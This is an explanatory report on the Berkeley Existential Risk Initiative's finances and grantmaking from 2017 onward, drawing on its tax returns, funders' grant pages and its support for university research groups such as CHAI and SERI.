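# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative's finances and grantmaking, 2017 to 2026

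## How BERI began and what its tax returns show

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that supports people working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath began running it in 2020, according to the wiki entry *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. BERI is not part of any university, but much of its work is paying for staff, services and purchases that university researchers need. It has also made grants, at first largely with money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and for some years it housed MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. From 2017 to 2024 it took in $35.4 million and spent $31.2 million.

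BERI exists because universities hire and buy slowly. A research group with money in its account may still have no quick way to pay a web developer or staff an event outside office hours. A small charity can sign a contract with a freelancer in days and end it just as fast. In its first tax return, BERI described its strategy as taking on "ethical and legal responsibility, as a collaborator" for projects that reduce existential risk. That wording appears in Siviq's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a page on a website that republishes charities' returns. By its 2021 return, the strategy had become giving university groups "free services and support". In its goals for 2024, BERI described its job as unblocking tasks that are hard or impossible to get done through university administration.

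### The first $50,000

Critch incorporated BERI in February 2017 and asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $50,000. The fund pools donations and grants them to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. On 21 March it paid $14,838.02, which was all the money it had. The EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants) provided the rest.

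The fund's manager explained the grant in Long-Term Future Fund's *March 2017* (2017). The manager thought the basic idea made sense because an independent vehicle could help researchers faster than a university could. The manager also knew Critch, trusted him to make it happen, and expected to be able to check within a year or two how helpful BERI had been. The grant seemed competitive with the alternatives, too. The manager gave little attention to whether someone else would have funded BERI anyway, reasoning that a new venture would naturally come to this fund first and that BERI's other potential backers would give their money fairly wisely in any case.

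The manager made this $15,000 grant mostly on trust in one person, with a plan to reassess later. For a grant of that size to a charity one month old, it's hard to see what else the manager could have relied on.

### Open Philanthropy's $403,890

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave BERI $403,890, which was 27 times the size of the previous grant and matched the main sum BERI had requested in a seven-page proposal. At that point BERI had about $50,000 available: $30,000 on hand, nearly $15,000 in pledges and a $5,000 loan that it had to repay within the year.

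The budget covered a year and a half. BERI wanted $162,490 for its core operations and $241,400 for contractors who would work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley. It listed a further $245,810 as a "stretch" goal, to give the same contractors more work, some of it for other researchers. Possible uses included office snacks, travel booking, workshops and grants for visiting researchers. Open Philanthropy's award did not include the stretch money.

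The core money was for a part-time deputy director, a part-time operations manager and a contract writer. The deputy mattered most, since Critch was an unpaid executive director with a full-time research job and wanted to spend at most one day a week on BERI. For CHAI, BERI planned six contract roles, roughly in this order of priority:

- a machine learning engineer, to release CHAI's software, reproduce published results and build working versions of theoretical algorithms
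- a generalist for odd jobs
- an event coordinator
- a typesetter for papers
- a Python developer
- an illustrator

BERI argued that young academics have little reason to do much of this work because academic careers reward papers, but that a contractor heading for industry might be glad to have a finished product to show.

BERI also had a policy of trying new people on small projects, typically for two months, before offering them anything that needed serious onboarding. It expected to go through several people for some roles and budgeted for several trial periods per role. A university group would struggle to do this, and BERI presented the policy as one of its advantages.

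The proposal contains little about results. BERI wrote that its outcomes were difficult to predict because it had operated for only a very short time and because part of its purpose was to respond to needs as they arose. It offered its collaborators' satisfaction as a proxy for success, to the extent that it had chosen good collaborators. It promised to track the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, researcher satisfaction (perhaps as hours saved) and contractors' hours, but said it would share those records only with funders, in confidence. The evidence that would best show whether the model worked was therefore private from the start, so outsiders have to rely on BERI's finances.

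Open Philanthropy explained its reasoning in two paragraphs of *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2017). It had the impression that academic institutions often struggle to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. It valued BERI insofar as BERI could provide that support to CHAI, and thought it plausible that other institutions would benefit later.

### How to read a Form 990

Form 990 is the yearly public return in which a US charity reports its income, spending, assets, pay and grants to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It's the only source that covers BERI's finances in every year from 2017 to 2024, but some of its features can mislead.

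Timing matters most when reading BERI's tax returns. BERI uses accrual accounting, under which a charity generally records a gift as revenue when it receives the gift or a firm promise of it, even if the money will pay for work several years later. A large gift therefore produces a surplus in one year and deficits in the next few. Those deficits come from spending the gift and don't mean that the charity is in trouble.

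At the end of 2024, BERI had net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $4.31 million, according to its tax return on Siviq. Donors had restricted $3.42 million of that to particular purposes or periods, so BERI could spend only the remaining $891,498 as it saw fit.

Grants to US organisations are the easiest to follow, because Schedule I of a charity's return names each organisation that got more than $5,000. The named recipients account for all of BERI's grants to US organisations in 2024, but not in 2021. BERI reported $592,982 of such grants in 2021, and Siviq lists only one recipient, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, with $531,227. For the schedule to be complete, the remaining $61,755 must have gone to at least thirteen organisations that each got $5,000 or less. That's possible, since BERI gives small sums to university groups, but the schedule may also be incomplete.

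Grants abroad are much harder to trace because Schedule F lists the region, amount and type of activity but not the grantee's name. BERI sent $618,336 of the $847,312 it granted in 2023 abroad, nearly all of it to Europe, according to Siviq. Schedule I lists only two recipients and $66,380 in grants.

The public copy also leaves out who gave the money. Charities list large donors on Schedule B, but the IRS removes the names, addresses and amounts before release. Some of the donors can still be identified, because foundations and other charities name their grantees in their own returns. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a page in a commercial grants database, lists $19.6 million in gifts to BERI from nine funders between 2020 and 2024. That is about four-fifths of BERI's $24.6 million revenue over those years, though the funders' fiscal years may differ from BERI's. But $12.9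 million of the gifts came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which hosts donor-advised funds, so the returns name the foundation as the giver, not the person who chose BERI.

Giving through donor-advised funds also distorts the one official measure of how broad BERI's support is. On Schedule A, a charity adds up the part of each large private donor's gifts that exceeds 2% of its total support. For 2017 to 2021 that excess was $8.5 million out of $13.9 million, or 62%. For 2020 to 2024 it was 11%. BERI may have become somewhat less dependent on a few rich people, but the IRS doesn't apply the threshold to gifts from publicly supported charities, which generally include the hosts of donor-advised funds. If one wealthy donor switched from personal cheques to a donor-advised fund, the percentage would fall even with no new donors.

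### Eight years of returns

The totals below come from BERI's returns for 2017 to 2024, as Siviq reproduces them.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | $8,278,780 | $668,662 | $7,610,118 | $7,610,118 |
| 2018 | $1,668,068 | $3,839,522 | −$2,171,454 | $5,438,664 |
| 2019 | $860,570 | $3,505,219 | −$2,644,649 | $2,857,038 |
| 2020 | $1,951,993 | $2,804,516 | −$852,523 | $2,004,515 |
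| 2021 | $2,796,484 | $2,449,349 | $347,135 | $2,372,706 |
| 2022 | $6,862,246 | $3,434,694 | $3,427,552 | $5,800,258 |
| 2023 | $7,268,852 | $6,952,488 | $316,364 | $6,116,622 |
| 2024 | $5,758,271 | $7,565,461 | −$1,807,190 | $4,309,432 |

The first phase covers only 2017, when BERI took in $8.28 million, more than in any year since, and spent 8% of it. The July grant from Open Philanthropy made up about 5% of that revenue. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, most of the rest came in December, when Tallinn gave about $5 million.

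BERI used the 2017 surplus to cover its deficits in 2018, 2019 and 2020, which totaled $5.67 million, about three-quarters of the surplus. Revenue in 2019 was only $860,570, and without the money left over from 2017 BERI could not have spent nearly as much as it did.

Grants fell from 55% of BERI's spending in 2020 to 25% in 2021 and 15% in 2022, as more of the money went on staff, contractors and other costs of providing services. In 2022 BERI closed its original grants programme and passed what was left to another organisation, according to its return on Intellispect's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Spending doubled in 2023, with MATS as the largest programme, and reached $7.57 million in 2024, three times the 2021 figure. Revenue fell in 2024, so BERI met part of the cost from money it had booked earlier.

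In all but two years, BERI's net assets equal the previous year's net assets plus the current year's surplus or deficit. They were $63,023 higher than that sum at the end of 2019 and $21,056 higher at the end of 2021. Neither difference changes the overall account of BERI's finances. BERI explained the 2021 difference in a note to that year's return as "Recovery of prior year grants", meaning that money it had granted in an earlier year came back. The 2019 difference may have the same cause, but that is a guess.

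A larger puzzle is in Schedule A of the 2021 return, where BERI listed the gifts it received in each of the previous five years. It reported $7,552,565 for 2017 and $698,695 for 2018, which are $726,215 and $969,373 less than its total revenue for those years. Investment income was only a few hundred dollars, too little to explain the differences. The form excludes "unusual grants" from this count, which could explain them. If so, such grants made up more than half of BERI's 2018 revenue.

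The table also omits a sister organisation. In 2018 BERI's leaders set up the BERI Support Fund, a separate charity, to support BERI's mission by making grants. The fund filed its own return, which Siviq shows as reporting one gift of property worth $1,532,801 and no grants paid in 2018. Adding that gift to the money BERI itself received that year nearly doubles the total. BERI closed the fund in 2022.

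### Reports, audits and the Donations List Website

BERI publishes more than the law requires. Its *Transparency* page, last updated in July 2025, links to annual reports for 2020 to 2023, which describe the activities behind the totals. The 2020 and 2021 reports end with checkable predictions for the following year. The page also lists donors. For donations from donor-advised funds, it sometimes names the adviser, whom the tax returns don't identify, instead of the legal donor. But BERI names only people who have given explicit permission and combines everyone else in one line per year.

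BERI lists audited financial statements for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023. For 2019 it lists only a review, in which an accountant checks that the figures are plausible without testing the underlying records, and for 2018 it lists nothing. BERI spent $7.34 million in those two years, most of the money it had raised at the start. Outside checking was therefore weakest when BERI was paying out its first big gifts, though this is not evidence that anything went wrong.

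The Donations List Website, a database that Vipul Naik runs, is useful for BERI's early years because it can supply names that the tax returns omit. It lists publicly announced donations, including gifts to BERI and grants from it, and often quotes the stated reason for a gift. It misses unannounced donations and does not track the salaries and purchases that make up most of BERI's later spending. The site describes its data as preliminary, so it is better for finding individual grants than for measuring the size of a programme.

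Cause IQ, another charity database, showed BERI's California registration as delinquent in March 2025, with the status "May Not Operate or Solicit for Charitable Purposes". California generally applies that label when a charity is behind on its filings or fees, and the label alone does not suggest misuse of money.

There is no public return for 2025 yet. On 20 November 2026, Charity Navigator's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* still used the 2024 return. The delay is fairly normal. A charity whose year ends in December can extend its deadline to mid-November, BERI signed its 2023 return on 11 November 2024, and databases take time to add new returns. For 2025 and 2026, this report has to rely on funders' grant pages and BERI's own announcements.

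## Jaan Tallinn's money and the grants of 2017 to 2019

Jaan Tallinn had funded work on existential risk for years before he gave to BERI. He co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts, according to Fortune (2020). He had also given money to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley charity that does technical research on making advanced AI safe. FLI and MIRI were the first two charities to get grants from BERI.

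### Where the $8.28 million came from

Five gifts or groups of gifts explain about two-thirds of BERI's 2017 revenue. Timelines Wiki supplies the December entries.

| Donor | Month in 2017 | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| Long-Term Future Fund, EA Giving Group and a personal donor-advised fund | from March | $50,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | July | $403,890 |
| Jaan Tallinn, for the grants programme | December | about $5,000,000 |
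| Casey and Family Foundation, unrestricted | December | $100,000 |
| Anonymous donor, unrestricted | December | $100,000 |

These add up to about $5.65 million, which leaves roughly $2.6 million from unknown sources. That remainder could be off by a few hundred thousand dollars because the figure for Tallinn's gift is rounded. At least $1.9 million of it must have been gifts, since BERI later reported $7.55 million in gifts for 2017.

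Some of the missing money probably came from Tallinn earlier in the year. BERI had little money of its own in July, and Open Philanthropy's grant was for other work. Yet by the end of November BERI had committed $270,000 in grants to other organisations, so somebody must have funded the grants programme before Tallinn's December gift. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which later took over much of this grantmaking, credits the programme's money to "donations" from Tallinn, in the plural. But an earlier gift of $270,000 would have covered those grants, so they don't show that Tallinn gave the whole $2.6 million.

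BERI spent only $668,662 in 2017 because at least $5.2 million arrived in December, too late to spend much of it that year. The grants that BERI announced or approved in 2017 total $470,000, or 70% of its expenses if it booked them all that year.

### Grants to organisations

The table combines the grants on Timelines Wiki, which stops in April 2018, with two later ones that MIRI announced.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
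|---|---|---:|---|
| September 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Not stated |
| September 2017 | FLI | $100,000 | Not stated |
| October 2017 | FLI | $50,000 | Not stated |
| November 2017 | Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) | $20,000 | Conference on AI, ethics and society |
| December 2017 | MIRI | $100,000 | Year-end fundraiser |
| December 2017 | Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) | $100,000 | Not stated |
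| January 2018 | CFAR | $800,000 | General support, to help buy a permanent venue |
| February or March 2018 | CFAR | $100,000 | Development of LessWrong 2.0 |
| February or March 2018 | AAAI | $5,000 | Symposium on AI and society |
| April 2019 (announced) | MIRI | $600,000 | Not stated |
| April 2020 (announced) | MIRI | $300,000 | Not stated |

CFAR, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, got $1 million in about four months. Of that, $800,000 went towards its venue, which was more than BERI had spent in all of 2017. The last $100,000 was for a new version of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI.

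Critch had close ties to the two largest recipients, which received $2.1 million of the $2.275 million in the table. He co-founded CFAR and had worked as a research fellow at MIRI, according to his biography on the Survival and Flourishing Fund site. This doesn't show favouritism, because the field was small, Tallinn had supported MIRI independently, and BERI's published bylaws include a conflict-of-interest policy. The two charities' share would probably also be lower in a complete list. But someone judging these grants would want to know whether Critch stepped out of the decisions, which is unclear from the announcements.

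The table is least complete for 2018. Its entries for that year total $905,000, but BERI's expenses were $3.84 million. The other $2.9 million paid for staff and contractors, grants to individuals, and any grants to organisations after April.

### How much BERI mattered to MIRI

BERI's two grants to MIRI in 2017 equalled almost a tenth of MIRI's $2.1 million budget that year. The December grant went into a fundraiser that brought in about $2.5 million, according to MIRI (2017).

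MIRI then grew quickly. In 2018 it spent just over $3.75 million and raised just over $5.1 million. MIRI's review of that year lists fundraising highlights as small as $115,000 but none from BERI, so BERI probably made no large grant to MIRI in 2018.

The $600,000 grant came the following spring. MIRI (2019) announced it together with a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy, and said both organizations were already among its largest funders of the previous few years. BERI's grant equaled 16% of MIRI's 2018 spending.

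MIRI expected another $600,000 from BERI in early 2020 and included it in its estimate of its reserves. The grant turned out to be $300,000, and MIRI (2020) told its supporters to lower the estimate by the difference. The four grants total $1.1 million, equal to 29% of MIRI's spending in 2018 alone. BERI was an important funder for MIRI, but MIRI could have kept going without it.

### Oversight of the grants

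Critch played a key role in making the grants that Tallinn paid for. His public statements about oversight at the time were mostly about personal ethics. In an October 2017 BERI blog post about growth and ethics, he referred readers to two essays on his own site about "deserving trust". In one, he wrote that he wanted to know for himself that he was acting in a way that deserved the trust of the societies and institutions that had empowered him. That may well have guided his decisions, but outsiders can't check that.

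The BERI Support Fund was a more formal attempt. Timelines Wiki says it was incorporated in January 2018 and created more oversight of grantmaking, though the timeline's compiler, Issa Rice, added "(how?)" after the oversight claim. The fund paid no grants in 2018, so it can't have done much to oversee grantmaking that year.

It is unclear what happened to the fund's $1.53 million of property. Cause IQ lists returns from the fund for 2018 and 2019 and gives its return type as Form 990-EZ. This is a short return for charities with receipts below $200,000 and assets below $500,000. The fund was too big to use that form in 2018, so the label presumably describes its 2019 return. If so, by the end of 2019 the fund had given away at least $1 million of the property, or the property had lost much of its value.

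BERI also started two smaller projects:

- **Computing grants.** BERI announced these on 1 December 2017 as an experiment. The timeline lists no recipients.
- **The Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative (BAXCI).** BERI announced it on 7 April 2018. Anna Salamon of CFAR joined BERI as a volunteer to manage it. The announcement mentioned no specific plans, and there is no sign of a budget.

BAXCI did tie BERI more closely to CFAR, which had just received its $1 million.

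### The 2018 project grants for individuals

BERI wrote much more detailed rules for its grants to individuals. In 2018 it set aside $750,000 for "project grants" to people whose work would need less supervision than a contractor's. Applicants could come from any country.

BERI capped funding for a full-time project at $300,000 a year, including salary and expenses, and reduced the cap in proportion for part-time work. Someone working on a project one day a week could get up to $60,000 a year. No more than $150,000 a year could go to salary, reduced in the same way for part-time work, and the rest had to go to project expenses. A grantee could also ask BERI to keep some of the grant and pay expenses or contractors directly, so that this part didn't count as the grantee's income. At the maximum rate, the whole budget would have paid for two and a half full-time projects for a year.

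The selection had two phases:

1. Candidates applied by 30 June 2018 and could ask one or two people to recommend them. A committee ranked the projects, and BERI planned to fund them from the top until the budget ran out.
2. By 31 August BERI would notify the top applicants. They then had time to negotiate with their employers over working hours and intellectual property where necessary. If some of them had no acceptable agreement after four weeks, BERI could invite people from a shortlist instead.

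A grantee could work no more than 50 hours a week for BERI and all other employers combined, and any employer who would lose some of the grantee's time had to agree in writing.

If a grantee worked for a university or public charity, BERI gave up all its intellectual-property rights to that employer, partly to simplify negotiations and partly because it was glad for other charities to gain the knowledge. It would not do this for companies, but an applicant from a company could submit an offer from the employer with terms favourable to BERI, which the committee would consider in the second phase. This made the grants simplest for academics and people at nonprofits, who were also the people BERI already worked with.

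The committee had to have at least three members, each with at least a year of leadership, management or research experience at an institution focused on humanity's long-term survival. At least 21% had to come from outside BERI. A committee of three or four needed only one outsider, so people from BERI could hold a clear majority. The members were anonymous, so applicants had no way to spot a conflict of interest.

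BERI assigned an investigator to each project and accepted that some would fail. A grantee who didn't finish had to write a report explaining the difficulties and lessons. If BERI thought the person had not made a strong effort and the lessons weren't particularly valuable, it could ask for the money back. One commenter on the EA Forum worried that this would undermine the financial security that made the grants useful. BERI replied that it was quite unlikely to reclaim a grant, and offered to check in regularly or agree in advance on what would count as a strong effort.

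BERI ran the competition in the autumn of 2018 with money from Tallinn. The tax returns don't list the winners or what each received, so they can't be used to judge whether the elaborate rules led to good choices. On Form 990, BERI had to report only the number of individual grantees in the United States and the total they received.

### How the programme became the Survival and Flourishing Fund

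In 2019 BERI announced that it would hand off the work of granting Tallinn's money to charities. Critch would oversee the transfer and probably keep advising Tallinn independently. BERI would keep making grants to individuals connected with its university collaborations. It left open whether it would hold another competition like the one in 2018.

The successor was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. SFF says BERI's organisational grants programme gave it about $2 million in 2019. The money went into a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and assesses applications and recommends grants, and the foundation pays them.

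SFF's first round, in the third quarter of 2019, made six grants totalling $880,000. Of that, $500,000 went to FLI, CFAR and LessWrong, all of which BERI had funded before. Another $60,000 went to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, whose *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported the grant and described SFF as a new donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley foundation.

The second round opened in September. In *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open until October 4th*, Habryka (2019) announced plans to give out $1 million to $2 million. SFF could fund only charities, so individuals needed an existing charity to sponsor them. SFF therefore had no direct replacement for BERI's competition for individuals.

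This round used the "S-Process", short for "Simulation Process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) explains in its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019). Six Recommenders estimated how much good additional money would do at each organisation. The two Funders, SFF and Tallinn, decided how much weight to give each Recommender. A spreadsheet then simulated many ways the Funders could delegate their money, and the Funders could adjust the results before settling the final amounts.

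The process favours organisations that at least one Recommender is excited about over those that everyone mildly likes. Any Recommender could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but a Funder could still make the grant privately. The published list may therefore omit some grants that resulted from the round. It may also include some that were never made, since SFF warned that practical difficulties could stop a few.

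Critch was one of the five Recommenders who agreed to be named, along with Alex Flint, Alex Zhu, Eric Rogstad and Oliver Habryka. CFAR received $150,000 from SFF and $50,000 from Tallinn in this round, so Critch still had ties to grantees under the new system, but the public now knew who most of the Recommenders were.

The table adds up the grants that SFF lists for its first four rounds.

| Round | From SFF's donor-advised fund | From Tallinn |
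|---|---:|---:|
| Third quarter of 2019 | $880,000 | none listed |
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | $920,000 | $1,090,000 |
| First half of 2020 | $650,000 | $920,000 |
| Second half of 2020 | $432,000 | $2,705,000 |

BERI's $2 million covered both 2019 rounds and left about $200,000 for 2020. By late 2020 most of the money came from Tallinn without passing through BERI's grants programme or SFF's account. SFF has since grown, and it expects to distribute $63.64 million in its main 2026 round, almost eight times BERI's entire revenue in 2017.

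BERI does not appear as the payer of any grant in these four rounds, but it may have paid one. SFF's list for the first half of 2020 shows $20,000 for MIRI from SFF's own account and $280,000 from Tallinn, which together equal the $300,000 that MIRI credited to BERI that April. BERI may have paid the grant with Tallinn money it still held, or MIRI may have used the old programme's name for money from the new one. The match could also be a coincidence, since all the amounts are round numbers.

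### Was the $2.5 million the same transfer?

One database of charity filings lists $2.5 million from BERI to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, $500,000 more than SFF says it received in 2019. The recipient matches, so the figure very probably includes the transfer to SFF. It is less likely that BERI paid the whole amount in 2019.

BERI spent $3.51 million in 2019. If $600,000 of that was for MIRI and $2 million was for SFF, about $900,000 was left for staff, contractors and all other grants. If the SFF payment was $2.5 million, only about $400,000 was left. By comparison, BERI spent around $1.26 million on expenses other than grants in 2020.

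BERI probably sent about $2 million in 2019 and more later. SFF had recommended $2.45 million in grants from its account by the middle of 2020, which would fit a second payment of about half a million dollars. But this is a guess, because Tallinn or someone else could have added the extra money instead.

### The last grants, in 2022

BERI closed the old programme in 2022 with two grants. It gave $70,125 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, through CFAR. It gave $20,996 to Survival and Flourishing through Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that receives money for projects with no charity of their own. The two grants total $91,121, about 1% of what BERI took in during 2017.

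BERI may have sent Survival and Flourishing a much larger sum the year before, when it gave $531,227 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs. The charity's name isn't enough to establish that, because on SFF's lists it also receives grants for GCRI and for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on food supply after global catastrophes.

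## Support for university research groups since 2017

BERI calls its arrangements with university research groups "collaborations". It began the first one in 2017 with CHAI at UC Berkeley, while spending far more on grants. By 2021, collaborations were its main work.

### How a collaboration works

In its 2023 call for applicants, BERI listed equipment, software, food, an Uber account for travel and experts for research support as common requests. A researcher who needs equipment asks a contact at BERI, for instance by email or on Slack. If BERI agrees, it buys the equipment, so the researcher doesn't have to go through the university's purchasing office.

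Hiring takes more steps. For CHAI's machine learning engineers, it went roughly like this:

1. Open Philanthropy talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support.
2. In January 2019 it gave BERI $250,000 to hire engineers, temporarily or permanently.
3. BERI hired and paid the engineers, who worked on its collaboration with CHAI.
4. BERI reported the cost as its own spending on staff or contractors.

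If Open Philanthropy had given the $250,000 to UC Berkeley instead of BERI, CHAI would have had to hire the engineers under the university's rules. Funders can also give to both. Open Philanthropy had already funded CHAI's launch through UC Berkeley, so the university received the group's core funding and BERI handled work that needed more flexibility.

BERI makes some grants within its collaborations. These made up 13% of the cost of its main collaborations programme in 2023 and 23% in 2024, according to the returns on Siviq. Stanford University received a $250,000 grant in 2024, probably as part of this programme.

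BERI reported $279,826 of "program service revenue" in 2023 and $673,250 in 2024, after none in 2022, although it describes its services as free. Its tax returns don't list the paying customers, who may have had no connection to the university groups.

### From Critch to Bernath

Bernath took over from Critch in 2020. Critch stayed on as president and board chair, unpaid and working about an hour a week, according to later tax returns. Bernath was a full-time employee and earned $116,251 in 2022, according to Intellispect.

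Until 2023, Bernath was also the only full-time member of what BERI calls its core staff. BERI had 17 employees in 2022, so most presumably worked on particular collaborations or programmes.

BERI narrowed its stated strategy to university groups at about the same time. Its earlier strategy had allowed any project that its research collaborators judged important for reducing existential risk, provided that reducing this risk was their main career ambition and intellectual focus. For a while afterward, BERI still promised "flexible funding" on its home page to a wider network of think tanks, nonprofits and individual researchers.

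In January 2020, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $150,000 for general support, intended to help it establish new collaborations. BERI then opened its services to a wider set of groups. In its first open call, BERI said it had provided over $1 million of support to groups at UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. In its June 2021 call, it gave the figure as over $2 million.

The returns for 2020 and 2021 fit this account. BERI's non-grant spending rose by almost half, from about $1.26 million to about $1.8 million, while its total spending fell.

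### CHAI at UC Berkeley

CHAI was BERI's first collaborator, and more money can be clearly linked to it than to any other collaborator. The table excludes gifts that covered both CHAI and other groups.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---|
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $241,400 (budgeted) | Contractors |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
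| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $705,000 | Engineers or researchers for one year, other support for two |
| 2024 | Future of Life Institute | $365,000 | The collaboration in general |

These add up to $1.56 million. The November 2019 grant suggests that the engineers had been useful, or at least that Open Philanthropy still wanted CHAI to have them, but Open Philanthropy's description of it doesn't include any results from the first grant.

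The one machine learning engineer among the highest-paid staff in BERI's 2024 return cost $170,830 with benefits. At that rate, the $250,000 grant would have paid for about a year and a half of one engineer's work. BERI had two such engineers in 2023, at $182,185 and $150,987, but they may have worked for groups other than CHAI. The description of a 2021 gift from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, refers to a separate "machine learning research engineer program".

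CHAI also shared in three gifts from Founders Pledge: $1,596,000 in 2021, $318,000 in 2022 and $881,000 in 2023. Grantable lists each gift's purposes but not how much went to each. The 2022 gift was for CHAI and "ALL", probably the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at UMass Amherst. The 2023 gift was for CHAI, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) and the London branch of the MATS training programme.

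### Did Critch have a conflict of interest?

Critch is known as a research scientist at CHAI, but the exact dates of that post are unclear from BERI's returns and Open Philanthropy's grant pages. According to BERI's 2017 proposal, he had a full-time research job, which is consistent with his already being at CHAI. If he held the CHAI post while running BERI, he was leading a charity that raised money to help his own research group.

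Such an overlap would have been useful because Critch would have known what CHAI needed. BERI didn't pay him, but he could still have benefited through better support for his own research, or favoured CHAI over groups he knew less well.

In its 2023 return on Siviq, BERI said that officers had to disclose their interests every year, that it monitored compliance with its conflict-of-interest policy, and that two of its three voting board members were independent. It reported no grants to related persons and no business relationships with its officers or their families. These answers describe BERI several years after Critch stopped running it. The same answers for earlier years wouldn't settle the question, because the form doesn't clearly cover a job at a university group that gets free help.

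According to Open Philanthropy's page on the January 2019 grant, BERI staff reviewed the page before publication, and Daniel Dewey, the grant investigator, reviewed but didn't write it. The page doesn't discuss a conflict of interest or specify whether the professors and students who informed the decision belonged to CHAI. If they did, the main evidence for the grant came from people who stood to gain from it but were also best placed to know whether CHAI needed engineers. That would be a reason to check their view, but not to dismiss it.

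### Oxford and Cambridge

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge were two of BERI's early collaborators. BERI's *Mission* (2021) names them alongside CHAI.

Only one gift on Grantable's list is for either group alone: $20,000 from Founders Pledge in 2020 for the collaboration with CSER. The much larger Founders Pledge gift of 2021 was for six purposes:

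- CSER
- FHI
- CHAI
- the machine learning engineer programme
- work on AI governance by Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart
- the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI)

There is no reason to think each received an equal share, which would have been $266,000. It is also unclear from the stated purposes what BERI bought for FHI and CSER.

BERI's returns do not identify payments to Oxford or Cambridge, because Schedule F lists foreign grants only by region. The 2023 return lists $586,336 in grants to organisations in Europe and $191,200 to seven individuals there, but BERI's total foreign grants were too small to include both amounts. BERI probably counted the individuals' grants twice, in which case European organisations received about $395,000. Oxford and Cambridge could have received all, some or none of that.

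BERI usually helps university research groups by paying suppliers and workers instead of the university, so even a complete list of its grantees would omit most of this help. In 2023, it spent $249,413 on services in Europe, excluding grants, and reported 25 people working there. That is about $10,000 per person, so many of them were probably part-time or short-term contractors.

FHI closed in April 2024. BERI still named Oxford as a collaborator in its 2024 return, but it gave the same list of universities as in 2023, so it may have copied the text without updating it. Its spending on services in Europe fell by 31% that year to $171,223, and its grants there fell by more than half. The end of the FHI work could explain some of this, as could changes at Cambridge or in other European projects. It's unclear whether BERI moved any of its FHI staff or money to another Oxford group.

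### Stanford

BERI spent its money for SERI mostly on a summer research fellowship that matched students with mentors in existential risk reduction. Open Philanthropy gave $210,000 for stipends in 2021 and $400,000 for the fellowship in June 2022.

Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates the first grant to May 2021, while Longterm Wiki, a website that collects grant records, dates it to March. Open Philanthropy probably decided on the grant in March, because its page for the 2022 grant refers to "March 2021 support."

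Tallinn gave another $333,000 through SFF in the first half of 2021, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*. The three grants total $943,000. Tallinn's grant was for general support, so BERI could presumably spend it on things other than the fellowship.

### How SFF's money reached BERI

SFF's grants to BERI probably came through Founders Pledge. The stated purposes of Founders Pledge's gifts, such as "general support of BERI/CSER collaboration", are worded like the title of SFF's grant for SERI. The amounts are also consistent. According to the EA Forum's wiki entry, SFF had given BERI over $1.6 million by July 2022, and Founders Pledge gave $1,616,000 in 2020 and 2021 combined.

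The $333,000 for SERI may be part of the $1,596,000 gift from 2021, in which case adding the two would count the $333,000 twice. The larger gift made up 57% of the donations BERI received that year.

Donors for 2020 are harder to identify. BERI reported $1,947,582 in gifts, of which Grantable lists only $777,723. Some of the rest may have come directly from individuals, whose tax returns aren't public.

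The wiki entry also lists donations by July 2022 of over $7 million from Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, $100,000 from the Future Fund and about $5 million from other donors. With SFF's share, the total is about $17 million. That is plausible, since BERI's revenue from 2017 to 2021 was $15.6 million and the total also includes gifts from early 2022.

### Trial collaborations

BERI finds most new groups through open calls, to which research groups and individual academics can apply. In the early calls, BERI asked for people working on "longtermist" projects, which aim to improve the long-run future. By 2023 it asked instead for research that aligned with its mission.

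Many of the groups BERI selects begin with a trial, which BERI describes as smaller and more exploratory than a main collaboration. One early project was at Teesside University in England. The university's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund* lists it as research into existential risks from AI, running from January to December 2021, but the university doesn't give the amount of funding.

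BERI's university collaborations grew from 14 in January 2022 to 37 in January 2024. BERI said it took on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year. It did not separate trial groups from main ones, so the average cost of a trial is unknown.

The returns do give the total cost of each programme:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Main collaborations | $2,262,810 | $3,732,201 |
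| of which grants | $295,750 | $854,055 |
| Trial collaborations | $220,664 | $196,602 |
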